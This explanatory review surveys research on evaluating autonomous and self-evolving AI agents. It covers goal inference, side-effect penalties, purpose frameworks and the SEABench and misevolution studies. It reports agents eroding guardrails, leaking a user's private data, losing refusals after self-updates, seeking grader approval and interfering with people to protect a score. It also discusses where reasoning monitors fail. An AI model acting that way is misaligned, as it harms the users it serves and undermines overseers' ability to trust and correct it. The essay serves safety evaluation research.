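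A larger problem is that the method cannot distinguish reasoning that the agent didn't write down from reasoning that never happened. Claude Opus 5 had the highest evidence score, 0.78, but it averaged 0.08 for experiment, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5, and had no revision score. Shi and colleagues explain that a model whose record omits its reasoning scores low on experiment because its experiments have few written propositions to test. A low experiment score can therefore reflect how little of a model's reasoning its developer discloses. Only the reward-hacking score avoids this problem, because it is based on actions alone.

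Nobody has yet tested what happens when an agent has information about these scores or is trained against them. The median run took 652 calls to the judge model, so the method suits occasional reviews better than constant monitoring.

### Why one record fits several goals

An agent can work carefully towards something its owner doesn't want, so the evaluator also has to infer its goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simple case in which the agent begins by stacking block O on block R. This move fits any goal that has O on R in the final arrangement, and a language model asked to infer the goal rated every candidate equally likely. In another case, the agent had already stacked several blocks, and the model picked out the most likely goal.

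Watching an agent for longer helps only if the candidate goals eventually lead to different actions, as they would for the two milk-sorting robots once a good carton arrived. A model that seeks its grader's approval looks just like one that serves its user until gaining approval and serving the user require different actions.

An agent's records are also ambiguous because its behavior depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. People can infer what a dog believes about unattended food because they know it wants the food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers are often unsure of both an AI system's goals and its beliefs. A robot that never opens the medicine drawer may be obeying a rule, or it may believe the drawer is empty.

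Even a known goal doesn't settle what an agent will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many good outcomes as possible. It has learned exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients, some of whom have a certain blood pressure that also affects the outcome. Now the hospital wants to use it for patients taking a second drug that gives everyone that blood pressure. The authors construct two sets of beliefs that fit all the records equally well. Working through their equations gives these rates of good outcomes:

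| | Ordinary patients | With the second drug, first set of beliefs | With the second drug, second set of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first set of beliefs will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second set will choose treatment 0. The hospital could not tell which AI it has by collecting more records from ordinary patients, no matter how many it collected.

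The records still narrow the possible range of the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage, from between −100 and +100 percentage points to between −40 and +80. Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition for when an observer can rule out a choice completely, which is generally easier if the new circumstances were already common in the records. All this assumes that the AI is competent and that the observer knows its goal. If the goal is unknown too, even more explanations will fit the records.

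### Testing for a goal, then looking inside

Evaluators can reduce the ambiguity by setting up situations in which different goals lead to different actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, try to reach a goal square on a grid. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model saw the whole map as text, and the researchers compared each move with the shortest route.

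The agent made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Its moves could mean either that it has something like a second goal or that it wrongly believes the key will help.

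They therefore tried to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity by training a small separate network, called a probe, to predict what each square contained. The decoded maps were right for roughly 70% of squares and placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average. The researchers then worked out the best moves on these maps and found that, on average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if its decoded map had been correct. This suggests that many of its failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from pursuing something else.

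The figure is probably too high. On an open floor, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The share was 88.4% on nearly open grids but 37.4% in mazes, where only one direction is ever correct. Overall, the true map also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did.

The researchers used a second probe to try to read the model's plan. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. Directly altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, so the evidence that these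 maps guide its behaviour is weak.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found stronger causal evidence in a larger model that writes code. They gave it programs to write in several steps, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, whose output represented the next step. A description generated from these heads three tokens before the model began a step matched what it then did about 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the heads' output into a program in another language, the model usually wrote code for the same step in that language. Cutting these heads off from the instructions did little harm, though, so the model must have other ways of keeping track of what to do.

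In Sen Sharma and colleagues' main experiments, the prompt spelled out each step, so the researchers knew what a correct description looked like. They also report informative descriptions in other settings, including of a misaligned model's intentions. But if a robot has picked up a goal nobody gave it, the evaluator has no known goal to check the description against. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and if the robot changes its own network, the evaluator may have to find the relevant heads again.

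## Safety requirements that apply whatever the task

An evaluator who cannot list a robot's future tasks or infer its goals from its records can still write down what people want regardless of the task. A robot in a fruit shop should not crush pears or hit customers, whether it is sorting, packing or doing a job nobody has thought of yet. These requirements can stay the same while the robot's tasks and skills change. People can state them directly as general purposes, or an evaluator can measure how much the robot's actions limit what anyone can do afterwards.

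### When curiosity gets in the way

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, call the underlying difficulty the autonomy-alignment problem. People want a robot to learn by itself, but also to learn useful things and respect limits. Open-ended learning is arguably the hardest case, because nobody guides the robot's exploration. A curious robot left alone in the shop overnight might waste hours learning to spin a price tag, or it might destroy the owner's stock by tearing open bags or smashing jars.

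Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested a way to reduce the wasted time. A simulated arm stood among three coloured cubes and two boxes. The user told it, for example, to learn to manipulate blue objects, and a language model identified the relevant ones. The arm started exploring near those objects and earned rewards for novelty, for coming within 15 cm of a relevant object and for lifting one by 5 cm. It handled the relevant cube better than two methods that explored everything, and it learned to put the cube in a box, which the other methods had not begun to learn, but it did somewhat worse on unrelated tasks.

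This remedy does not reduce damage and could increase it, because a robot that has to learn about fruit will handle the shop's stock at night instead of a price tag.

### Purposes, goals and states

A purpose is what designers or users want a robot to learn, do or avoid, stated independently of any particular environment. For example, "sort the fruit into separate containers" is a purpose. In one shop it might mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate, and in another, putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate. Baldassarre and colleagues call these local versions goals.

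Their framework has three levels: people, the robot and the environment. People have purposes and goals, and the robot has internal versions of both. A robot purpose, also called a desire, is either a need that the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged, or a mission that the robot learns from people. Each state of the environment either satisfies a given goal or does not.

A person and a robot may describe the same shop differently. Let *f*ₕ(*s*) be the person's internal description of state *s*, and let *P*ₕ be the set of descriptions that belong to the purpose. Let *f*ᵣ and *P*ᵣ be the robot's equivalents. In environment *d*, the two purposes pick out these states:

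*G*ₕ(*d*) = all states *s* in *d* for which *f*ₕ(*s*) is in *P*ₕ

*G*ᵣ(*d*) = all states *s* in *d* for which *f*ᵣ(*s*) is in *P*ᵣ

The robot is aligned with the purpose if *G*ₕ(*d*) = *G*ᵣ(*d*) in every environment. Suppose the owner wants the robot to sort by kind, but it has learned to sort by colour. In a shop with yellow bananas and red apples, both rules produce the same arrangements, and only a green banana or a yellow apple would reveal the difference. The sets can also differ because the robot fails to perceive something. If a pear has a bruise underneath that the robot's camera can't see, the robot will accept a crate the owner would reject.

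The condition can count a robot as aligned even when it seeks outcomes that a person wants to avoid. Baldassarre and colleagues define a purpose as everything to which a person assigns a nonzero utility, which can include outcomes to avoid, with negative utilities. If a person gives crushed pears a utility of −1 and a robot's built-in need gives them +1, both purposes cover the same states, so the robot counts as aligned. Learned missions don't have this problem because the framework copies the person's utilities into them. For built-in needs, an evaluator has to compare the utilities as well as the states.

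### Four measurements on a fruit-sorting robot

Baldassarre and colleagues divide the autonomy-alignment problem into four parts: matching robot purposes to human ones, grounding them in local goals, arbitrating between competing purposes, and acquiring the competence to achieve the goals. They discuss how designers might solve each part, and an evaluator can also test an agent on each one.

To test matching, the evaluator can ask the owner and the robot separately about cases that don't depend on any one shop, such as whether the purpose covers tomatoes, or whether overripe bananas should go with the other bananas or in the waste. The evaluator then counts how often their answers agree.

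Testing grounding requires real arrangements of fruit. Suppose the evaluator photographs 20 arrangements in each of two shops and asks the owner and the robot which ones satisfy the purpose. In the first shop, both accept the same ten. In the second, the owner accepts ten and the robot twelve, with eight in common. The overlap is the number of arrangements both accept divided by the number either accepts. It is 10/10 = 1 in the first shop and 8/14 = 0.57 in the second. Pooling the shops gives 18/24 = 0.75, which hides the poor match in the second. The formal condition covers every environment, so the evaluator should report the lower figure.

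An evaluator can see how a robot arbitrates between its purposes only when they conflict. One method that Baldassarre and colleagues describe multiplies the utility of an outcome for each purpose by that purpose's priority and adds the results. Suppose sorting has priority 5 and a utility of 1 per fruit, and avoiding damage has priority 10 and a utility of −1 per crushed fruit. In ten minutes, a careful robot sorts 30 fruit and crushes none, for a total of 150. A hasty robot sorts 60 and crushes 10, for a total of 300 − 100 = 200. The hasty robot scores higher because two extra sorted fruit are enough to offset a crushed one. An evaluator can find this ratio without looking inside the robot, by offering it faster but rougher ways of working and noting when it switches.

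A strict hierarchy that puts safety first rules out such trades. But if every grip carries some risk of bruising, a robot that minimizes bruises first will not pick up the fruit. Baldassarre and colleagues also mention choosing between incompatible purposes at random, with probabilities that favour those with higher weighted utilities. This suits ordinary tasks better than prohibitions, because a prohibition would sometimes lose to another purpose. With weighted utilities of 5 for avoiding damage and 3 for sorting, and the formula's remaining parameter set to 1, the robot would still put sorting ahead of avoiding damage 12% of the time.

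Their example is a robot that visits a person by day and has to keep its battery charged. With a priority of 10 for visits and 2 for charging, the robot risks running out of power, and at night it passes close to the sleeping person. The user lowers the priority of visits to 5 and assigns a negative utility to approaching the person at night. The eight trials in the example are hypothetical, but they show how a user can correct a purpose after seeing what the robot does. An evaluator could set up the same conflict again after each correction.

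How competence should be scored depends on the purpose. If the owner only wants the fruit sorted somehow, the robot needs to achieve just one acceptable arrangement reliably. If the purpose is to learn to manipulate fruit for later jobs, the robot should be able to produce every relevant arrangement, or as many as possible. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time on eight arrangements and 20% of the time on two others. If the required success rate is 80%, the robot is good enough for an owner who needs one arrangement but not for an owner who needs all ten. Its average success rate of 76% resembles the REAL score, but covers only goals that belong to the purpose.

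These competence scores reward reaching a state, so they don't work for "do not crush fruit", which requires the robot to avoid a state throughout the run. An evaluator therefore has to watch the whole run and count every crushed pear, including any the robot throws away before anyone inspects the crates. For simplicity, Baldassarre and colleagues limit their formal treatment to end states and leave out conditions that a robot has to maintain. They also leave detailed treatment of ethical constraints to later work.

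### What researchers have measured so far

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro measured parts of this in *From Language to Drives* (2026). Their system uses three language models. The first asks the user questions until the purpose is clear, the second turns that purpose into weighted missions, and the third writes a formula, called a drive, for each mission. The drive should fall to zero only when the mission is complete.

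One test of matching used 45 vague requests, such as "Place the apples where they belong", and compared the system's final description with an ideal one written in advance. The similarity between their text embeddings started between 0.4 and 0.6 and rose to high, stable values once the user answered questions. A picture of the desired result didn't raise the final similarity much, but it cut the average conversation from 4.5 rounds to 3. A serious weakness of the measure is that it compares only the general content of the two texts. A description that put the red apple on the left and the green one on the right would probably score close to 1 against an ideal with the sides reversed.

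An expert then judged whether the missions and drives were valid. On the hardest purpose, stacking cylinders by size, the drives failed in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that repeated translations of a clear purpose gave essentially the same drives, while an ambiguous purpose often gave different ones. Comparing repeated translations is a useful check because it needs no answer key. If the translations differ, the robot should ask more questions before it acts.

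Even drives that look sensible can fail to account for harm. The published drive for the red apple reaches zero once the apple's horizontal position passes 0.5, the middle of the table. If the robot could still track an apple that had rolled off the right-hand edge, the drive would still be zero with the apple on the floor. One of the other drives reaches zero only when the gripper is holding the red apple, and another only when it is holding the green apple, so the four drives can never all be zero at once when the apples are on opposite sides. The weights, which rise through the sequence, may prevent this conflict from causing trouble in practice.

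In the final test, a robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, it consistently succeeded in three or four iterations, close to the minimum. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues used both a simulated and a physical robot but did not report separate results for each, and they did not measure harm.

Their funding came partly from PILLAR-Robots, a European project on purposeful robots with planned demonstrations in fruit handling, education and industry. The project runs from October 2022 to September 2026, according to *intrinsic motivation*, a page from ISTC-CNR, an Italian institute taking part. The European Commission's summary on CORDIS, *Purposeful Intrinsically motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots*, reports that tests in real settings had started by March 2025 while the partners were still refining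 their performance indicators, but it contains no scores. CORDIS also lists a report on indicators for picking, sorting and packaging fruit, and guidelines for testing such robots. So researchers have measured how well a robot turns a request into a purpose and acts on it, but they have published little evidence on how robots arbitrate between real purposes or on damage.

### Counting the tasks a robot makes impossible

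People who give an agent a task may not mention everything it should avoid damaging. A shopkeeper might tell a robot not to crush the fruit but forget to mention the vase beside the till. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that earns its usual reward plus a bonus for keeping later tasks possible. The aim is to protect things like the vase without having to name them.

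In a simple example, the robot's later task is equally likely to be any of ten, two of which need the vase, such as arranging flowers in it. A task counts as 1 if the robot could finish it at once, a little less for every step it would take, and 0 if it is impossible. If we ignore the steps, the future-task score is 10/10 = 1 with the vase intact and 8/10 = 0.8 with it broken. If the robot instead moves the vase to a high shelf, each of the two tasks might take five extra steps. If each extra step multiplies a task's value by 0.99, the two tasks keep about 95% of their value, and the score falls by about 0.01 instead of 0.2.

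The designer chooses a weight *β* for this score. If cutting through the flower display saves time worth 0.1 in ordinary reward, the robot will go round the vase when 0.2*β* exceeds 0.1, which requires *β* to be greater than 0.5, and will break the vase if *β* is smaller.

A robot with this bonus could start to interfere with people. If a family eating the last pears would make three of the ten tasks impossible, the robot could protect its score by hiding the pears. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has reason to keep sushi from a hungry person. They address the problem by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. A later task counts only if the reference agent could have done it too.

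| What happens | Tasks the robot can still do | Tasks an idle robot could still do | Score without comparison | Score with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot goes round the vase and the family eats the pears | 7 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The robot breaks the vase and the family eats the pears | 5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The robot goes round the vase and hides the pears | 10 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Breaking the vase lowers the agent's reward by 0.2 either way, but the agent no longer gains anything by hiding the pears. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments, the comparison removes the incentive to interfere. In small grid worlds, their method avoided side effects better than penalizing irreversible actions did.

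Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalize change in either direction. They give the agent a set of extra reward functions, which it doesn't pursue but uses to measure its influence. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most it could earn under extra reward *i* if it took action *a* now and then did its best. Averaged over *n* extra rewards, the penalty is

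(1/*n*) × the sum of | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing) |

If each of the ten tasks has a reward of 1, breaking the vase changes two of the ten values, so the penalty is 0.2. Snatching the pears at the last moment keeps three tasks possible that would otherwise be lost, so the penalty is 0.3. Taking the absolute value of each change also discourages an agent from gaining power it doesn't need, such as by collecting the keys to every cupboard.

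In their small test worlds, randomly generated extra rewards were often enough to prevent damage, even though none of them described the objects at risk. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested the idea in SafeLife, a larger simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent can easily destroy patterns unrelated to its task. A single random extra reward reduced many of these side effects. In 2022 Alamdari and colleagues extended the approach in *Be Considerate* by having an agent take into account what others in its world would still be able to do. This is closer to what a shopkeeper cares about, since a robot may make its own later work easier by leaving crates where people trip over them. These experiments all used simulated grids, so they provide little evidence of how well a measure would work in a real shop.

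### Whose purposes, and which future tasks?

Somebody has to choose what counts as harm, and people disagree. A shopkeeper may want bruised fruit thrown away while a food bank volunteer wants to keep it. The framework of Baldassarre and colleagues allows for many people, each with several purposes, and uses priorities to settle conflicts between purposes the robot already has, but it has no rule for deciding whose purposes to include. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Guided by Explicit, Pluralistic Models* (2026), a position paper, proposes that people revise such purposes through open, participatory processes. It treats capture by one ideology and paternalistic results as serious risks. Participation could make the choice fairer, but it leaves open what a robot should do when the participants still disagree.

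Measures based on future tasks still depend on this choice, because someone has to decide which tasks to list. If the evaluator adds ten more fruit-sorting tasks, the broken vase rules out two of 20 tasks instead of two of ten, which halves the penalty for the same accident. Krakovna and colleagues address this by giving every possible final state equal weight, and Turner and colleagues by drawing rewards at random. Neither method requires anyone to list valuable objects, but a random sample also gives weight to things nobody cares about, such as the position of a crumb. Weighting the tasks by what people in the shop say they would miss would make the measure more relevant, but the result would again depend on who answers.

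Some harms don't reduce anyone's options. If a robot films a customer or frightens a child, all ten later tasks may still be possible. A list of explicit prohibitions is better for these cases, but it works best alongside the future-task score, which can catch accidents that nobody thought to prohibit.

### Does the penalty teach a robot to stand still?

A heavy enough penalty makes doing nothing the best policy, because even useful work can trigger it. For example, throwing out a rotten pear permanently rules out any later task that needs that pear. A designer can start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the robot begins to do its job, but at that point the robot may also cause some real damage.

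A damage penalty used only to judge a finished robot doesn't affect what the robot learns, but it could affect what developers submit. A ranking by least damage would put a motionless arm first, just as standing still beat almost every entrant in REAL's 2019 contest. Evaluators should report damage and competence as separate numbers. For an assigned task, they can also compare the robot with a careful agent that completes the same task. If the task is to discard a rotten pear and the robot also damages a vase, only the vase counts against it, because both agents discard the pear.

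Doing nothing is also a poor standard of safety in some situations. A robot that freezes while pouring boiling water will cause harm. The standard in such cases should be a safe way of stopping, such as setting the kettle down, and somebody has to define it for each kind of machine.

Comparing one step at a time creates another difficulty. Suppose a robot opens a tap and walks away. Just after opening the tap, it could still close it, so almost every later task is still possible and the penalty is small. At each later step, walking on leaves the tap running just as standing still would, so again there is hardly any penalty, even though the kitchen eventually floods. Designers can reduce this error by simulating what would happen if the robot stayed idle for a while after each choice, but this takes more computing and requires accurate predictions. Even without these simulations, an evaluator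 will detect the flood by comparing the whole run with one in which the robot never moved.

### Scoring harm while the robot is still exploring

During the intrinsic phase, the robot has no assigned task that could justify damage, so it is reasonable to compare it with an idle robot. In a simulator, the evaluator can run two copies of the same room, one with the exploring robot and one with a motionless robot. At regular intervals, the evaluator saves both rooms and checks which tasks on a hidden list are still possible in each. The loss at that moment is the share of listed tasks that are possible only in the motionless robot's room.

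Throughout the test, the evaluator should have these tasks attempted by one capable reference agent, or a planning program with full access to the simulator, rather than by the exploring robot. If the robot's own abilities were the measure, breaking a vase early in training would count as no loss, because a beginner can't arrange flowers even with the vase intact. The same accident would count as a larger loss as the robot learned. If the evaluator applied Turner and colleagues' absolute difference to the robot before and after training, new skills would count as harm.

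Suppose three robots each explore for 20 hours in a room with the same ten hidden tasks.

| What the robot does | Loss at the end | Average loss over 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase at hour 5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Blocks a doorway from hour 2 to hour 6, ruling out five tasks, then clears it | 0 | 0.10 |
| Breaks the vase at hour 19 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

An evaluator should measure how much an agent reduces the ability to do other tasks, both at the end of a run and on average during it. The final measurement misses temporary harm, such as a doorway that was blocked for a while when someone might have needed to get through. If the agent breaks a vase late in the run, the average makes the damage look almost harmless, even though it is permanent. The evaluator should also keep the list of tasks from the developers so that they can't design the agent to protect only the objects those tasks involve.

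In REAL, the evaluator could record each time an object falls and how fast it hits, before the simulator puts it back on the table. In the extrinsic phase, the evaluator can restore the room before each task and measure how much more damage the agent does than a careful agent would. Adding the results of the two phases together would be a mistake, because an owner may accept some breakages in a practice room but none in a kitchen.

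An evaluator testing a physical robot cannot run a copy of the same home in which the robot does nothing. The evaluator can instead photograph the room beforehand, replace fragile objects with cheap substitutes, and ask people afterwards which jobs they could no longer do. This is slower, and pets or visitors may have caused some of the changes. Records of contact forces and emergency stops would help to identify the ones the robot caused. Injuries and gas leaks need separate counts because averaging them with broken vases would make them look minor.

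Measuring harm this way can also help evaluators decide how long a robot should explore. REAL-X's performance levelled off after about 8,000 of its 15,000 exploratory actions. If damage had accumulated at a steady rate, nearly half of it would have come after the robot had stopped improving on the test. An evaluator who plots damage and competence against exploration time can see when improvement stops and recommend ending exploration earlier or moving the robot to a room where further practice can do less harm.

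## Comparing an agent's safety before and after it changes itself

A damage score, like any test result, describes an agent as it was when it was tested. A robot with fixed software stays the same until somebody installs an update, but a self-evolving agent changes its own instructions, memory, tools or weights after deployment, usually to do its work better. Any of these changes can make an earlier safety result out of date.

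### How a useful lesson becomes a hazard

Many self-evolving agents are language models that write down what they learn and consult these notes before later tasks, while the model itself stays as its developer trained it. Suppose a kitchen robot fetches the same pills every morning and notes that leaving the medicine drawer unlocked saves time. Its owner is pleased, and the note is harmless because the owner lives alone. When a grandchild comes to stay, the robot still follows the note and leaves the drawer unlocked, which is now dangerous even though nobody attacked the robot.

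Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. They argue that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent keeps it longer, gives it more authority or applies it more widely than the original situation justified. Helping with one task is evidence that an update is useful, but it does not give the agent permission to use the update elsewhere. They want evaluators to repeat safety tests as the agent keeps changing.

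A bad note can affect every later task for which the agent consults it, while an ordinary mistake affects only one. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that such failures tend to cluster in a small number of learning histories. An average over many agents could therefore look acceptable even if a few had gone badly wrong.

### A twin that does not learn

If an agent fails a safety test in June that it passed in January, the cause may be what it learned, bad luck, or a change in the test. A paired design rules out most of the explanations other than learning. The evaluator starts with two identical copies of the agent and lets only one update itself while it works through a series of tasks. The evaluator then switches off learning in both copies, so that neither can learn from one safety test before taking the next, and gives them the same tests. Any difference in their results comes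 from the updates or from chance, and repeating the runs reduces the role of chance.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, state the comparison formally. Let *q* be a task drawn from a task distribution, *c* its safety constraint and *y* what the agent does. The indicator *ψ*(*y*, *c*) is 1 if the agent respects the constraint and 0 if it violates it. The safety of agent *A* is the average

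*J*(*A*) = E[*ψ*(*y*, *c*)]

If *A*₀ is the agent before learning and *A*ₖ is the same agent after *K* updates, misalignment has emerged when

*J*(*A*ₖ) < *J*(*A*₀)

An agent that respected its constraints on 95% of tasks before learning and 90% afterwards meets this criterion, even if it now completes much more work. An agent that stayed at 60% does not, because the criterion covers only declines in safety and not safety that was low throughout. Das and colleagues call the decline endogenous misalignment when it results from the agent's own updates in response to ordinary tasks and feedback, with no attacker involved.

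### What SEABench varies

The agents in SEABench are personal assistants to a fictional woman called Alice. They work with 89 files of her data, including emails, appointments, bank records and health data. The same record can be necessary for one request and inappropriate for another. For example, Alice's insurance number belongs on a claim form but not in a message to a friend.

Each experiment lets the agent change only one part of itself. The agent may rewrite its controller files, which contain the standing instructions it reads before every task; change how its memory stores, retrieves and condenses information; or create and revise tools and skills, which are reusable procedures that can include program code.

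The tests check for four kinds of harm. In a privacy violation, the agent reveals more than the task and the recipient require. In contextual boundary collapse, it carries information, permissions or rules into a setting where they don't apply. In hallucination, it presents incomplete evidence as fact. In guardrail erosion, it loosens the requirements for confirmation or authorization before it acts.

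Combining the three changeable parts and four harms with four areas of life, such as professional work and personal administration, gives 48 sequences. Each has five tasks the agent can learn from and five safety tests, making 480 task instances in total. The learning tasks encourage the agent to be more efficient, complete or consistent, but none includes a request to drop a safeguard. The agent receives feedback on whether it completed a learning task and may try up to three times, but it never receives feedback on safety.

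Every safety test must be possible to complete without breaking its constraint. A violation is therefore never the unavoidable price of doing the job.

### 316 failures against none

Das and colleagues ran all the sequences with three models, for a total of 720 safety tests. The evolved agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks and their unchanged twins 35.7%. The evolved agents also committed 316 violations that met the standard for attribution to earlier updates, a rate of 43.9%, while the twins committed none.

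| Evolved agents, grouped by | Violations in 240 tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model: Kimi K2.5 | 146 | 60.8% |
| Model: Grok 4.3 | 98 | 40.8% |
| Model: GPT 5.6 Luna | 72 | 30.0% |
| Change: tools and skills | 134 | 55.8% |
| Change: controller instructions | 93 | 38.8% |
| Change: memory | 89 | 37.1% |

The kind of harm made little difference. Privacy violations occurred in 40.6% of the relevant tests, and each of the other three harms in 45.0%. The model mattered much more, and it affected which changes were dangerous. Kimi failed 70.0% of the memory tests and Grok only 18.8%, although memory looks like the safest part to let an agent change. A developer would therefore have to test the particular combination of model and changeable parts it planned to release.

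The zero for the twins is unsurprising, because Das and colleagues selected tests that the twins passed. Since an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task, and may not make any relevant update, the researchers built a pipeline that searches for failures. For each sequence, it starts with 12 candidate learning tasks and 12 candidate safety tests, then keeps five learning tasks that lead to the intended kind of update and five safety tests that the unchanged agent completes safely. A language model then rewrites each test up to five times, looking for a version on which the evolved agent fails while its twin stays safe. Finally, an attribution judge, also a language model, scores how far an earlier update explains the failure, and the failure counts only if the score is at least 4 out of 5.

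Such a search could find apparent failures even if learning had no effect. Suppose two identical agents each break a rule at random a quarter of the time. The chance that one particular agent fails a test while the other passes is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. With five versions of the test, the chance of this happening at least once is about 65%. The attribution judge is supposed to reject these chance results, so the headline figure depends heavily on how reliably it does so.

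The results for every version the pipeline tried, including discarded ones, are better evidence. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the evolved agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and their twins 833 times (24%). In 514 cases only the evolved agent failed, and in 242 only the twin did. If the updates had made no difference, these two numbers should have been about equal. Learning therefore very likely reduced safety on these tasks, although the published *p*-values overstate the certainty because their calculation assumes that rewrites of the same test are independent.

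The search by Das and colleagues shows that such failures exist and how they can arise, but the 44% and 32% figures are not estimates of how often an assistant would cause harm in use. Das and colleagues compare their pipeline to red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and acknowledge that the histories it finds may not be representative. The rate of harm in ordinary use could be far lower, and putting a confidence limit on it would require tests drawn at random from that use.

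### From insurance forms to a dinner note

One of the failures began when a Grok agent handling Alice's benefits paperwork added a permanent rule to its instructions, which required it to include her complete member ID, group number and employer in every benefits, insurance, reimbursement and form-preparation task. The rule is a sensible way to avoid incomplete forms.

In a later test, Alice asked for a casual note telling her friend Bob that she might be late for dinner because she was still finishing household administration. The evolved agent's draft included her member ID, insurance group numbers, bank balance and account number, while its twin stayed safe on the same test.

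The example is ambiguous because Alice explicitly told the assistant to give Bob her member IDs and banking details. The agent failed by complying without questioning whether a friend needed them. The new rule also covered only paperwork and did not mention bank accounts, so it cannot fully explain the result. Das and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the agent with its twin can trace a failure only to the learning process as a whole. An evaluator could test whether this rule was responsible by deleting it from the evolved agent and repeating the request several times.

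### When models are the judges

Kimi K2.5 was one of the three models under test, and it also rewrote the tests and judged completion, safety and attribution. Das and colleagues compared its safety verdicts with those of GPT 5.6 Sol on 1,360 cases. If Sol's verdicts are taken as correct, Kimi flagged 96.7% of the violations, and 93.6% of its flags were correct. They also compared Kimi's verdicts with 70 human labels. Kimi flagged every violation the people had found, but two of its 25 flags were false alarms.

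If the same share applied here, about 25 of the 316 reported failures would be false alarms, and the conclusion would not change. The true share could be larger, because the search continues until it gets the required pair of verdicts, and a judge's mistake can produce that pair. The published checks also don't cover the attribution judge, whose verdicts matter most for the claim about cause.

Some verdicts are debatable even when the judge has read the evidence correctly. A Luna agent wrote a hike-coordination skill that hid booking references only if the caller turned on an option. When Alice asked the agent to reply to her hiking club, it wrote a version for her with the references and one for the club without them. Das and colleagues count this as a privacy failure because the answer contained both versions. Leaving redaction off by default is a poor choice, but the club would see the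 references only if someone sent it the wrong version.

### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Das and colleagues also looked for risks in the reasoning that Kimi wrote before answering. GPT 5.6 Sol annotated 480 of these records without seeing the outcomes, marking whether Kimi dropped each risk, such as an unsupported claim or a private detail, before settling on a plan. The twins dropped 72.2% of the risks and the evolved agents dropped 53.4%.

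In a monitor built from these annotations, a classifier flags suspicious patterns and a language model then checks whether the risk is still present in the latest plan. On 192 records kept for testing, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

Judging by the published percentages for each kind of change, it caught 9 of 10 failures involving instructions and 24 of 27 involving memory, but only 23 of 42 involving tools. Das and colleagues explain that an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the defect is in the code of a tool it calls. An evaluator would also need to inspect the tool or its output.

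With a false-positive rate of 9.7%, most of the monitor's alarms would also be false if harmful outputs were rare. In the test, 41% of the outputs were harmful. If only 1% were harmful in daily use, then in 10,000 requests the monitor would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flag about 960 safe ones, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real. The monitor also needs the full reasoning, but Grok's is encrypted and Luna provides only summaries. In those summaries, the share of unresolved risks fell slightly after learning instead of rising.

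### Misevolution on fixed tests

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They let agents change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the arrangement of steps by which one or more models produce an answer). They mostly used existing safety benchmarks, so the percentages they report do not come from a search for failures.

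A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it accumulated memories from ordinary programming tasks and 54.4% afterwards. The share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another experiment, an automatic optimizer improved a coding workflow over 20 rounds, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generated three answers and combined them, and the combining step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones.

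In the test of tools, the agents first did a harmless task that might lead them to write a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. Averaged over eight models, they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The test did not compare them with agents that had to write the same code afresh for the second task. Those agents might have made the same mistakes, so the figure does not show how much of the risk came from keeping and reusing tools.

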